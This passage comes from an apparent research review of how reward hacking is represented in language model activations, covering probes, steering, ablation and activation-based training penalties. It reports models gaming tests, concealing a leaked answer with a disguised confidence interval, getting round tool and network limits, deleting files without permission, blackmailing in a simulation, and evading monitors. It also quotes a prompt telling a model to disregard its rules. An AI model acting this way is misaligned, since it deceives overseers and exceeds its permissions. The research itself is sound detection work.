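A model can also nearly stop cheating without losing the ability to cheat. Beigi and colleagues took their model at about step 180, when it cheated in 40% of rollouts, and began rewarding it for passing the full set of tests. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But the team also questioned the model about a fixed set of cheating solutions, and the share for which its answers showed all three abilities stayed at about 73%. When they brought back the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

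If activations along the directions behave like these answers, they would stay high in a checkpoint that almost never cheats. A monitor for individual cheats would then raise many false alarms, but the same signal would be useful for deciding whether to train the model further on flawed tests. The team measured this persistence only in the model's answers, so we don't know whether the activations also persist.

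### Lying characters and wider misalignment

Meek and colleagues also steered their model while it wrote short stories. In each story, somebody asks the main character a direct question, and an honest answer would have bad consequences for the character. The model wrote 20 stories at each steering strength for each of six prompts, three of which were adapted from episodes of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Another language model recorded whether the character lied, evaded the question or told the truth.

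Steering towards cheating made the characters lie more and tell the truth less. Steering away had a smaller, opposite effect. The team suggests that this asymmetry might come from how they built the direction, how well it generalises to stories, or how often characters lie without steering.

The experiment shows that the direction affects more than code and tests, but a model that writes about a liar isn't itself lying. The words most strongly associated with the direction include "trick" and "disguise", so steering may only make the model more likely to write about trickery. Stories in which a character can cheat without lying, for instance by cutting across a field during a race, would help to test this. If steering increased cheating in these stories but didn't affect unrelated lies, the direction would be fairly specific to cheating. If it also increased violence and theft, the direction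 might represent bad behaviour in general.

For each saved checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues measured the share of cheating solutions for which the model's answers showed all three abilities, and how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The first measure explained 77% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.77). Neither measure uses an activation direction, so the correlation doesn't show that cheating and wider misalignment share one.

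Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints. The team notes that the abilities appeared about 45 steps before the misaligned answers, but the abilities could come first without causing those answers. To test for a shared direction, the team could record activations while the model answers the misalignment questions and check whether misaligned answers project more strongly onto the team's directions than aligned ones do.

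### One concept or several?

These results could come from a single general representation of cheating, from a broader one of trickery or dishonesty, or from several representations that partly overlap. Transfer tests alone don't easily distinguish these possibilities, because a direction computed from one kind of cheating usually mixes general and specific components.

Suppose that three kinds of cheating change the activations as follows, where only the first number is common to all of them:

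- editing the tests adds (1, 3, 0, 0);
- memorising answers adds (1, 0, 3, 0);
- flattering a grader adds (1, 0, 0, 3).

If each number also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, we get these AUROCs:

| Direction | Editing the tests | Memorising answers | Flattering a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from editing the tests | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Computed from editing the tests and memorising answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
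| The shared number alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A direction computed from one kind of cheating transfers poorly here even though all three kinds share a component, so poor transfer is not good evidence against a general representation. A direction computed from two kinds works well on both, but mostly because it combines their specific components, and it still works poorly on the third kind. Strong results from training on several kinds together are therefore not good evidence that the direction captures the general component.

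Probes for truthfulness behave much like this example. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. The paper presents this as evidence that general truth directions exist. The result shows that one direction can work on every domain in its training data, but not that it would work on a new kind of lie. Researchers can test that by leaving each domain out of training in turn and testing the probe on it.

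The researchers also found components specific to each domain. After removing four directions that worked across all the domains, they could still train probes that worked on one domain and were close to chance on the others. Steering along these specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident. This might help explain why Meek and colleagues did better on everyday prompts with a vector refitted to the task, although their vector also came from a different method.

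Studies of deception have found similar results. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the probe for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only half of the cases. Many probes worked well on several types, which the team attributes partly to a shared signal for the intent to deceive.

The clearest comparison between kinds of reward hacking comes from reward models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small non-linear classifier on a reward model's activations to detect answers that exploit that model. Classifiers trained on flattery detected excessive length, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Classifiers transferred much less well between either of these and cheating on code, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

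Training a language model to cheat at coding raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%, even though the training didn't reward sycophancy. One kind of cheating can therefore encourage another even when a detector for the first barely works on the second. The comparison between behaviour and detector is imperfect because the detector used the reward model's activations, not those of the model that was cheating.

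Overlapping representations fit these findings best. A single concept specific to cheating wouldn't easily explain the short stories, unless steering there only changed the model's choice of words. A single concept of dishonesty is hard to reconcile with Wu and Tang's experiment, where the deception direction tracked cheating much less well than the shortcut direction did. But this conclusion relies heavily on studies of lying and on a reward model, because the direct studies of cheating each test only one or two kinds of transfer, in different models. A stronger test would collect examples of several kinds of cheating from one model, compute a direction from all but one kind, and measure how well that direction detects the remaining kind.

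## Intervening on the direction to test whether it causes cheating

A direction can detect cheating on new problems and new exploits even if the model never uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model works, then measure whether the model cheats more or less often.

### Addition, ablation and capping

Let *v* be a direction, *h* an activation and *p* = *v*·*h* its projection. The three usual interventions replace *h* as follows:

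- addition: *h* + *sv*, which changes the projection from *p* to *p* + *s*;
- ablation: *h* − *pv*, which sets the projection to zero;
- capping: *h* − max(0, *p* − τ)*v*, which lowers the projection to a threshold τ if it is higher and otherwise changes nothing.

Using the direction (0.6, 0.8) again, suppose a cheating sentence produces the activation (5, 5), which has a projection of 7, and an ordinary sentence produces (1, −0.5), which has a projection of 0.2.

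| Intervention | Cheating activation | Its projection | Ordinary activation | Its projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Addition, *s* = −4 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (−1.4, −3.7) | −3.8 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.88, −0.66) | 0 |
| Capping, τ = 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |

Addition moves an ordinary activation by the same amount as one that needs to change, while capping leaves the ordinary one alone. Meek and colleagues favour capping for this reason, and because they had found that peaks in the projection predict cheating better than its average does.

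Ablation sets the projection onto the direction to zero, which may not be the neutral value. If ordinary reasoning had a projection of −6, ablation would raise it by 6 and push ordinary activations towards cheating. If researchers cap the projection instead, they can choose the threshold based on where ordinary and cheating activations lie.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) subtracts a fixed multiple of its cheating direction from the activations, either at every token or only when a separate score exceeds a threshold. It also counts how often the model falsely acts as if it has finished, which would show if steering had replaced one kind of cheating with another.

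### Sufficient, necessary or merely disruptive

If adding a direction makes an honest model cheat, the direction is sufficient to produce cheating in those contexts. If removing it makes a cheating model stop, the direction was necessary for the cheating, provided that the model did not stop merely because the removal damaged it. Researchers can check for such damage by measuring how many problems the model still solves honestly and by intervening with the same strength along control directions.

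Subtracting a large constant is a weaker test of necessity than ablation, because it can push the projection far below its normal range. Later layers might then respond to the unusual value rather than to the missing cheating signal. If ablation has no effect, the model may still have used the direction, because other directions can carry the same information and later layers can write it back.

### Steering a model on impossible tasks

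Meek and colleagues ran their 27-billion-parameter model twice on each of 30 ImpossibleBench tasks, giving 60 rollouts per setting, and also on the original, solvable versions of those tasks. They intervened at layer 35 on every reasoning token the model wrote. These are the results for their difference-in-means direction, where negative additions push away from cheating:

| Intervention | Rollouts that cheated | 90% interval | Honest submissions | Originals solved |
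|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 60 (27%) | 18–37% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 6 (10%) | 5–18% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 3 (5%) | 2–12% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 2 (3%) | 1–10% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 0–4% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 0–4% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 2 (3%) | 1–10% | 80% | 72% |
| Add −4 | 1 (2%) | 0–7% | 88% | 70% |
| Add −6 | 0 | 0–4% | 78% | 77% |
| Add −8 | 0 | 0–4% | 77% | 70% |

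The fall in cheating is too large to be chance, and it grows steadily as the cap tightens. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat two attempts at the same task as independent. The team chose ten of the 30 tasks because the model had cheated on them before, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the baseline rollouts were new attempts at the same 30 tasks.

The solve rate stayed between 70% and 77%, so steering did not severely impair the model. Smaller harm is harder to rule out with only 60 rollouts per setting. At that sample size, a measured drop from 75% to 70% is consistent with a true change anywhere from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 8.

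Steering away from cheating also pushes the model towards finishing, so it might cheat less partly because it submits before it has thought of a cheat. Honest submissions rose in every setting, which is consistent with both this explanation and a direct effect on cheating. However, the share of rollouts that ended in neither a cheat nor an honest submission also rose in all but one setting, from 13% at baseline to as much as 25%. A simple push towards finishing should have reduced that share. The team could separate the two effects by steering first along its vector for being about to act, and then along the part of the cheating direction perpendicular to that vector.

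The experiment also has no random or placebo direction, so we can't tell how much cheating would be prevented by adding any large vector at layer 35. Two other vectors worked about as well as the difference in means. Adding the optimised vector eliminated cheating at all three strengths, with solve rates of 72 to 82%, and adding the rule-citing vector cut cheating to 2 of 60 rollouts. These results are encouraging for reducing cheating, but they make it hard to argue that any one of these vectors is *the* cheating direction.

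Steering did no better than a prompt containing rules against cheating, which reduced cheating to 1 of 60 rollouts with a solve rate of 77%. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are easier to undo, and show that most of the cheating returned when the user's message told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They did not test steering against the same message, so their result does not show that steering is harder to undo.

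### When the solutions disappear too

*Steering Away From Shortcuts* shows why the solve rate matters. Subtracting its cheating direction throughout each rollout cut cheating from 7.8% to 1.0% of 103 tasks, but it also cut legitimate solutions from 23.3% to 13.5%. That is about seven fewer cheats and about ten fewer correct solutions. The 90% intervals for cheating are roughly 4 to 13% without steering and 0 to 4% with it.

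Steering throughout the rollout probably suppressed cheating in particular, rather than just making the model worse at coding. Only 14 of 24 correct solutions remained, which is a large loss. But if each of the eight cheats had had the same chance of remaining as a correct solution, one or none would be left only about 1% of the time.

Steering only while the model read the prompt gave a much less convincing result. Cheats fell from about eight to four and correct solutions from about 24 to 13. Both roughly halved, as we would expect if steering had damaged the model generally.

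The thesis also reports that, on the tasks where the model cheated most, steering on the prompt alone reduced cheating to zero with 31.3% of tasks solved, while steering throughout reduced it to 6.3% with 50% solved. These percentages would fit a subset of 16 tasks. If that is the size, the two methods differ by one cheat and three solutions, which is too few to choose between them.

### Ablating the abilities behind cheating

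Beigi and colleagues used the best controls of the three studies. They ablated their directions for judging correctness, predicting the tests and explaining exploits together, each at its own layer, and the cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points. Ablating random directions, directions computed from shuffled labels, or directions for success at coding reduced it by less. Adding the three directions made the model cheat more.

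Ablating the control direction for coding success cut the model's accuracy on ordinary coding problems from 61% to 44%, whereas ablating the three directions cut it only to 59%. If the fall in cheating came from damage to the model's coding ability, ablating the control direction should have reduced cheating more than ablating the three directions did.

Sampling error is probably not a serious problem either. If each of the 449 test problems contributed one rollout, the 90% margin of error on the 26-point drop would be about 5 points. But cheating had reached about 65% by the end of training, and if the experiment started from there, the model would still have cheated in about 39% of its rollouts.

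Ablation reduced cheating, but it also reduced narrow-honest solutions, which pass the flawed tests and only some of the full ones, and it increased ordinary failures. The model therefore became less able to produce programs that pass the flawed tests, whether by cheating or by partly solving the task, and did not go back to solving the problems. Beigi and colleagues therefore treat the directions as involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, "not as a clean mitigation".

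The directions come from the model's answers about finished programs, yet ablating them also affects the model while it writes one. But the ablation may remove knowledge of exactly what the tests check rather than a tendency to cheat, and that knowledge would also make it easier to pass the tests honestly.

### Penalising the direction during training

Steering a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers can also use a direction during training to keep the model from learning to cheat.

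Wu and Tang do this with a training method in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. They compute each answer's score on their shortcut direction and convert it to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the group's mean. Answers with a positive *z* then have their reward *r* reduced in one of two ways:

- additive penalty: *r* − α*z*
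- multiplicative penalty: *r* × (1 − ασ(*z*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

They set α to 2. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, so a successful cheat earns 3.5. If the cheat's *z* is 1, the additive penalty reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. The multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6, which is less than the honest attempt earns.

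"Discount", Wu and Tang's word for the multiplicative penalty, understates its effect. When α is 2, every answer with an above-average shortcut score gets a negative reward, even if it is correct and honest, because σ(*z*) is above 0.5 for any positive *z*. With α at 1, a cheat with a *z* of 1 would still get a reward of 0.94, more than an honest failure. This difference probably explains much of the sharp drop in Phi-4-mini's cheating rate, from 84.0% with α at 1 to 24.9% with α at 2.

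They compared the penalties with suppression, which removes any positive projection onto the direction at several layers while the model writes its answers, and with a penalty based on another language model's verdicts (Claude Haiku 4.5). They measured how often the model cheated when it had write access to the tests, and how often it solved the tasks when it did not.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
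|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model's verdict | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

For comparison, the models solved 15.2% and 6.8% of problems when Wu and Tang trained them without write access or any intervention. Adding the multiplicative penalty to that training barely changed these rates, which is surprising given how many honest answers it must have punished. Perhaps the honest answers with below-average scores were enough to learn from. The penalty also reduced cheating in two larger Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

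Suppression did much worse, and Wu and Tang suggest that the model learned to cheat without using the blocked direction. If so, the shortcut direction is not strictly necessary for cheating, at least after enough training for the model to find an alternative. But suppression acts only on activations whose projection onto the direction is above zero, and cheating activations may not always meet that condition. Choosing the threshold from the data would make the comparison fairer.

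The language model's verdicts did nearly as well as the multiplicative penalty on the direction. The table gives one figure per method, with no range across repeated training runs, so the gaps of 7 to 9 points in cheating are weak evidence that reading activations works better than reading the answers.

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared ways of using a probe's output. The team trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could overwrite the test function. Without intervention, the model cheated on about 79% of evaluation problems. The team tried penalising rollouts that a monitor flagged, and also tried dropping them from training (screening). They did three training runs with each method.

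The penalty worked better than screening. With a linear probe as the monitor, none of the three penalised runs ended in cheating or contained more than three successful cheats, while one of the three screened runs ended in cheating. Even with a perfect monitor, screening let cheating rise to 0.9%, because the model kept learning from related behaviour, such as overwriting the tests while also writing a correct solution.

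The probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet it outperformed an artificial monitor that had access to the true labels but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. When the penalty was based on that monitor, cheating emerged in one run and the average cheating rate was 15%. The team suggests that the probe may detect precursors of cheating. But accuracy counts missed cheats and false alarms equally, even though they have very different effects on training. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts are cheats. A probe that catches all ten and wrongly flags 20 honest rollouts is 80% accurate, and no cheat is rewarded. The artificial monitor is 90% accurate but misses one cheat on average, which training can then reinforce. The probe's advantage might come entirely from raising false alarms rather than missing cheats.

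Training that penalises a direction can lower the penalty by changing the model's activations without changing its behaviour. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, though there were too few such runs to show that the models had learned to evade the monitors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that probes that averaged over the whole response, or used only its last token, were highly sensitive to length, and that models evaded them as their responses grew longer. The researchers switched to a small non-linear network that learns which tokens to attend to, so the monitor no longer relied on a single fixed direction.

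*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a number game in which it could peek at a forbidden file. Penalising the projection onto a probe's direction suppressed the peeking, and the honest behaviour carried over to chess. The original probe became less reliable in places, but a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the information about cheating had moved rather than disappeared. However, the refitted probes were tested on rollouts that the original model had written, passed through the later checkpoints. The scores therefore show that the original model's cheating can still be detected from the trained model's activations, which is easier than detecting cheating that the trained model has learned to hide.

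### One vector, four effects

A direction may not be the model's concept of cheating even if pushing along it changes how often the model cheats. Hewitt ran two experiments to test the assumptions behind inferring concepts from such effects.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector *v* and four multipliers. Adding *v* times each multiplier made a language model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. If length measured the intensity of a concept, a longer vector should have produced more of the same effect. In the second experiment, two vectors steered the model towards different tasks, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If activations were simply sums of concepts, adding both vectors should have produced both effects.

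This is possible because the later layers are non-linear. Suppose that a unit in a later layer computes max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 5), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the projections on two vectors. If both projections start at zero, adding 3 to either one leaves the unit at zero, but adding 3 to both sets it to 1 and changes whatever the unit controls. Units with different thresholds can likewise make one vector have different effects at different lengths.

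One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference in means comes from activations the model produced, so it may be more likely to correspond to something the model uses. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, notes that optimised vectors steer better, and invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely. Hewitt also grants that additive steering and linear probes often work well and that some directions may behave linearly, but objects to treating linearity as a safe assumption.

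I think the experiments refute the general inference, because they show that a vector can steer well without standing for one concept. They don't show that this is true of any particular cheating direction. Meek and colleagues' difference in means behaved much as the linear view predicts. Tightening the cap reduced cheating from 10% to 5%, 3% and then zero, with no sign of a new behaviour taking over. Hewitt's objection is more likely to apply to their optimised vectors, because they were trained in a similar way to the vectors in the experiments and showed no meaningful words under the Jacobian lens. In either case, researchers should test a direction at several strengths and look for unintended effects.

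*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) reports a broader mismatch between steering vectors and the concepts they are meant to encode. If a steering vector encodes a concept, then decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should recover that concept's feature. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This could be partly due to the autoencoder, which may split a concept across many features or lack a feature for it.

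### Steering an answer instead of a concept

A vector can also appear to fix a problem by favouring one output. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model that failed to identify any contradictions. Given that Alice is married to Bob, for example, it accepted "Alice is married to Alice" as true. They subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes and added the resulting vector to activations near the end of the model. This raised accuracy on contradictions from zero to 100%.

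When the vector was then applied to questions where the right answer was that one statement does follow from another, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it now answered "contradiction" to many of these too. The vector had only made the word "contradiction" more likely, without teaching the model to recognise contradictions.

Their remedy is to find related questions that the model already answers well, apply the vector, and check whether it still answers them accurately. Meek and colleagues partly ran this test by measuring the solve rate on the original tasks, and their direction passed. A stricter version would use honest requests that resemble cheating, such as returning fixed values from a lookup table. If steering made the model refuse these requests, it would be suppressing certain actions rather than cheating itself.

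### Different vectors, similar machinery

Research on refusal may explain how quite different vectors can have the same effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the effects of steering inside three models of two to eight billion parameters. In two of them, it compared a difference in means with two kinds of optimised vector. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same connections between the model's parts. About a tenth of the connections accounted for at least 85% of the effect, and the connections identified for one vector also worked for the others.

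Attention determines which earlier tokens the model reads from and what information it copies from them. The researchers froze each in turn while steering. Freezing which tokens the model read from reduced the steering effect by only 9% on average, but freezing what it copied reduced the effect by 64%. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing what attention copies. Most of the effect also remained after the researchers set 85 to 96% of the vectors' entries to zero, so much of each vector was unnecessary.

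If cheating works in a similar way, the three successful vectors in Meek and colleagues' experiment could all act through the same mechanism. That mechanism would be a better candidate for the model's representation of cheating than any one vector. But Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and always compared vectors added at the same layer. A vector for an unrelated concept might use many of the same connections just because it is added at that layer. Repeating the analysis on cheating, with a placebo vector for comparison, would show whether the shared connections have anything to do with cheating.

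### Averages can hide opposite effects

A vector that works on average may still fail on individual tasks. In a thesis, Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The effects varied from question to question and were unreliable for many behaviours. Braun also reviews earlier work which found that steering can move some answers the wrong way. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, describes the same inconsistency and proposes that the effect of steering depends on where the activation lies in the dimensions perpendicular to the vector.

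A fall from 16 cheats to 6 could therefore mean that steering stopped 10 cheats, or that it stopped 13 and caused 3. At Meek and colleagues' stronger settings, steering can't have caused any cheating on the test tasks, because the model didn't cheat in any rollout. Where some cheating remains, as in the other studies, researchers should report results for each task separately, with enough attempts per task to tell a harmful effect from chance.

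Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. Vectors computed from different prompt wordings pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that reliability depends more on how the model represents a behaviour than on the exact vector. For cheating, researchers could check the first condition using only the differences that Meek and colleagues already compute within each rollout before averaging them.

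## Looking for cheating inside deployed frontier models

Anyone can record and change the activations of an open model, but only the developer can do this for the largest commercial models, so everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. Much of this appears in system cards, reports on how a company trained and tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's activations. Anthropic gave only selected partners access because the model is skilled at exploiting security flaws. The analyses used earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes some of the misbehaviour is rarer in the final version.

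### Flagging unusual transcripts

During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the team regularly sampled transcripts and searched the model's activations on them for signs of misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. To find the relevant features, they generated pairs of examples, one with a given concept and one without. The concepts included reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The team added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

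The team flagged a transcript for a feature if the feature's highest activation in that transcript would fall in the top 1% of a reference set. A language model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team discarded groups in which the deployed model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and read the most worrying of the rest.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had to complete a task in a web browser but used the application finder to run system commands, which its tools did not let it do. A "security bypass" feature was active as it did so. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt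 and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active in that episode.

These episodes involve breaking or stretching rules more than cheating in the narrow sense. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Each episode involved a different feature, but this isn't evidence that cheating has several dimensions, because the team found the episodes through those features, and a sparse autoencoder can split one concept among many features.

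Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the flags revealed, but never used the features' activations as a direct training signal.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 rollouts are hacks, and a probe catches 90% of hacks but flags 5% of honest rollouts. It catches 900 of the 1,000 hacks and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest rollouts, so only about 15% of its 5,850 alarms are correct.

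In general, if a share *r* of rollouts are hacks, and the probe flags a share *t* of hacks and a share *f* of honest rollouts, then

share of alarms that are right = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Cheating in production models may be much rarer than 1%. When Anthropic had another model review several hundred thousand training transcripts, about 0.2% showed the model gaining access it wasn't supposed to have. In about 0.05%, it tried to get around network restrictions, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. These are particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the total rate of cheating could be higher. The same probe would do far worse at these rates:

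| Share of rollouts that are hacks | Hacks caught per 100,000 rollouts | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

For half its alarms to be right, the probe could flag at most about 0.9% of honest rollouts if 1% of all rollouts are hacks, and at most about 0.045% if 0.05% are. Long rollouts make this harder. If its errors on each of 80,000 tokens were independent, a probe could fire wrongly on fewer than one token in a million and still flag 5% of honest rollouts. The real requirement is less strict, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and so errors on them tend to occur together.

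Using many features similarly increases the number of ordinary transcripts flagged. A threshold at the top 1% flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so with 20 unrelated features, about 18% would get at least one flag.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the probe's. Suppose a reviewer sees only the 5,850 flagged rollouts and also catches 90% of hacks with 5% false alarms. The reviewer would keep 810 hacks and about 248 honest rollouts, so 77% of the rollouts still flagged would be hacks. In practice the errors may overlap, since an honest rollout that discusses cheating could trigger a false alarm from both the probe and the reviewer.

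Whether 15% is good enough depends on the use. It would be a poor basis for automatically blocking a customer's work, but for a researcher looking for examples to read, it is 15 times better than picking rollouts at random. Anthropic used its flags to find transcripts to read, but doesn't report how many of the flags were right. To estimate how many cheats the features missed, the team would also need to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

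### An accident followed by a cheat

One of the most informative cases in the Mythos Preview system card is a rollout with both an honest part and a dishonest part. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

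No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation then became active as the model chose the interval.

The topic and the prompt stayed the same, so they can't easily explain this sequence. But the model also wrote out its reasoning about the interval, so a monitor that read the text could have caught the cover-up. The activations add some evidence that the search was an accident. That evidence is weak because it rests on the absence of a signal, and the autoencoder may have had no feature for what the model was doing.

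### Task cheating before and after post-training

Anthropic also tested whether post-training makes misbehaviour more likely. The team took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue from there. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had asked for increased the most with post-training, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common.

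Part of the increase could come from how the team chose the transcripts. Suppose two models cheat equally often, but on different tasks. If we keep only the tasks on which one of them cheated, that model will tend to cheat more than the other when we run both again. But the same selection also applied to deception and destructive actions, which did not increase, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

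The team could not trace the changes to particular internal representations. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. This complicates Wu and Tang's finding that their directions barely moved during training, because a direction can stay in place while its effect changes. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour.

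Steering gave another reason for caution, because suppressing and amplifying the same feature could both reduce a behaviour. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for access credentials. Suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

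Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. If so, a high activation could mean that the model is about to break a rule or to refuse. With Meek and colleagues' direction, by contrast, cheating fell steadily as they tightened the cap, although they didn't report pushing that model towards cheating on code.

### Desperation before a hack

A signal that precedes cheating can represent something else, such as an emotion concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across emotions.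 They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors represent emotion concepts, and the team stresses that this doesn't show the model feels anything.

The team tracked the projection of the model's activations onto the "desperate" vector while the model tried to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One test required an impossibly fast solution. The projection rose as honest attempts failed and was high when the model noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced. The model then wrote a function that checked the spacing of only a few entries and applied a formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists. The projection fell once the tests passed.

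The researchers steered the model on seven impossible coding tasks to test for a causal effect. A steering strength of 0.1 means adding a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation.

| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

When the team reversed each vector's sign, its effect on cheating also reversed, which is hard to explain by general damage to the model. The team tested only seven tasks, but the pattern was similar across most of them. In the printed example, the model cheated while steered towards desperation, but its text showed no visible emotion, so a monitor looking for frantic language would have missed the cheating.

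The "desperate" vector affects more than cheating. Steering towards it also made the model blackmail a company executive in 72% of runs of a simulated scenario, compared with none when the team steered away from it. The vector seems to represent pressure, which makes several kinds of misbehaviour more likely.

Anthropic saw similar patterns in Mythos Preview. When the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved, the projection on the "desperate" vector rose through repeated failures and dropped when it settled for a trivial special case. In another episode, the model tried 847 times to get around a tool that returned no output. The projection rose there too, but the model finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. A monitor based on this vector would raise a false alarm in such cases.

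Calm can also increase misbehaviour. Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while steering it towards frustration and paranoia made it take fewer. The team attributes this to positive emotions making the model act sooner and negative ones making it stop and think. The models and tasks differ, but the results are evidence against the idea that a single emotional scale controls all misbehaviour.

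### Turning an activation into a description

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers have looked for, and autoencoder features can find only those the autoencoder has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two copies of the model to describe activations in ordinary language. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

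The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without mentioning cheating, because if a cheating direction accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the score by only about 0.01.

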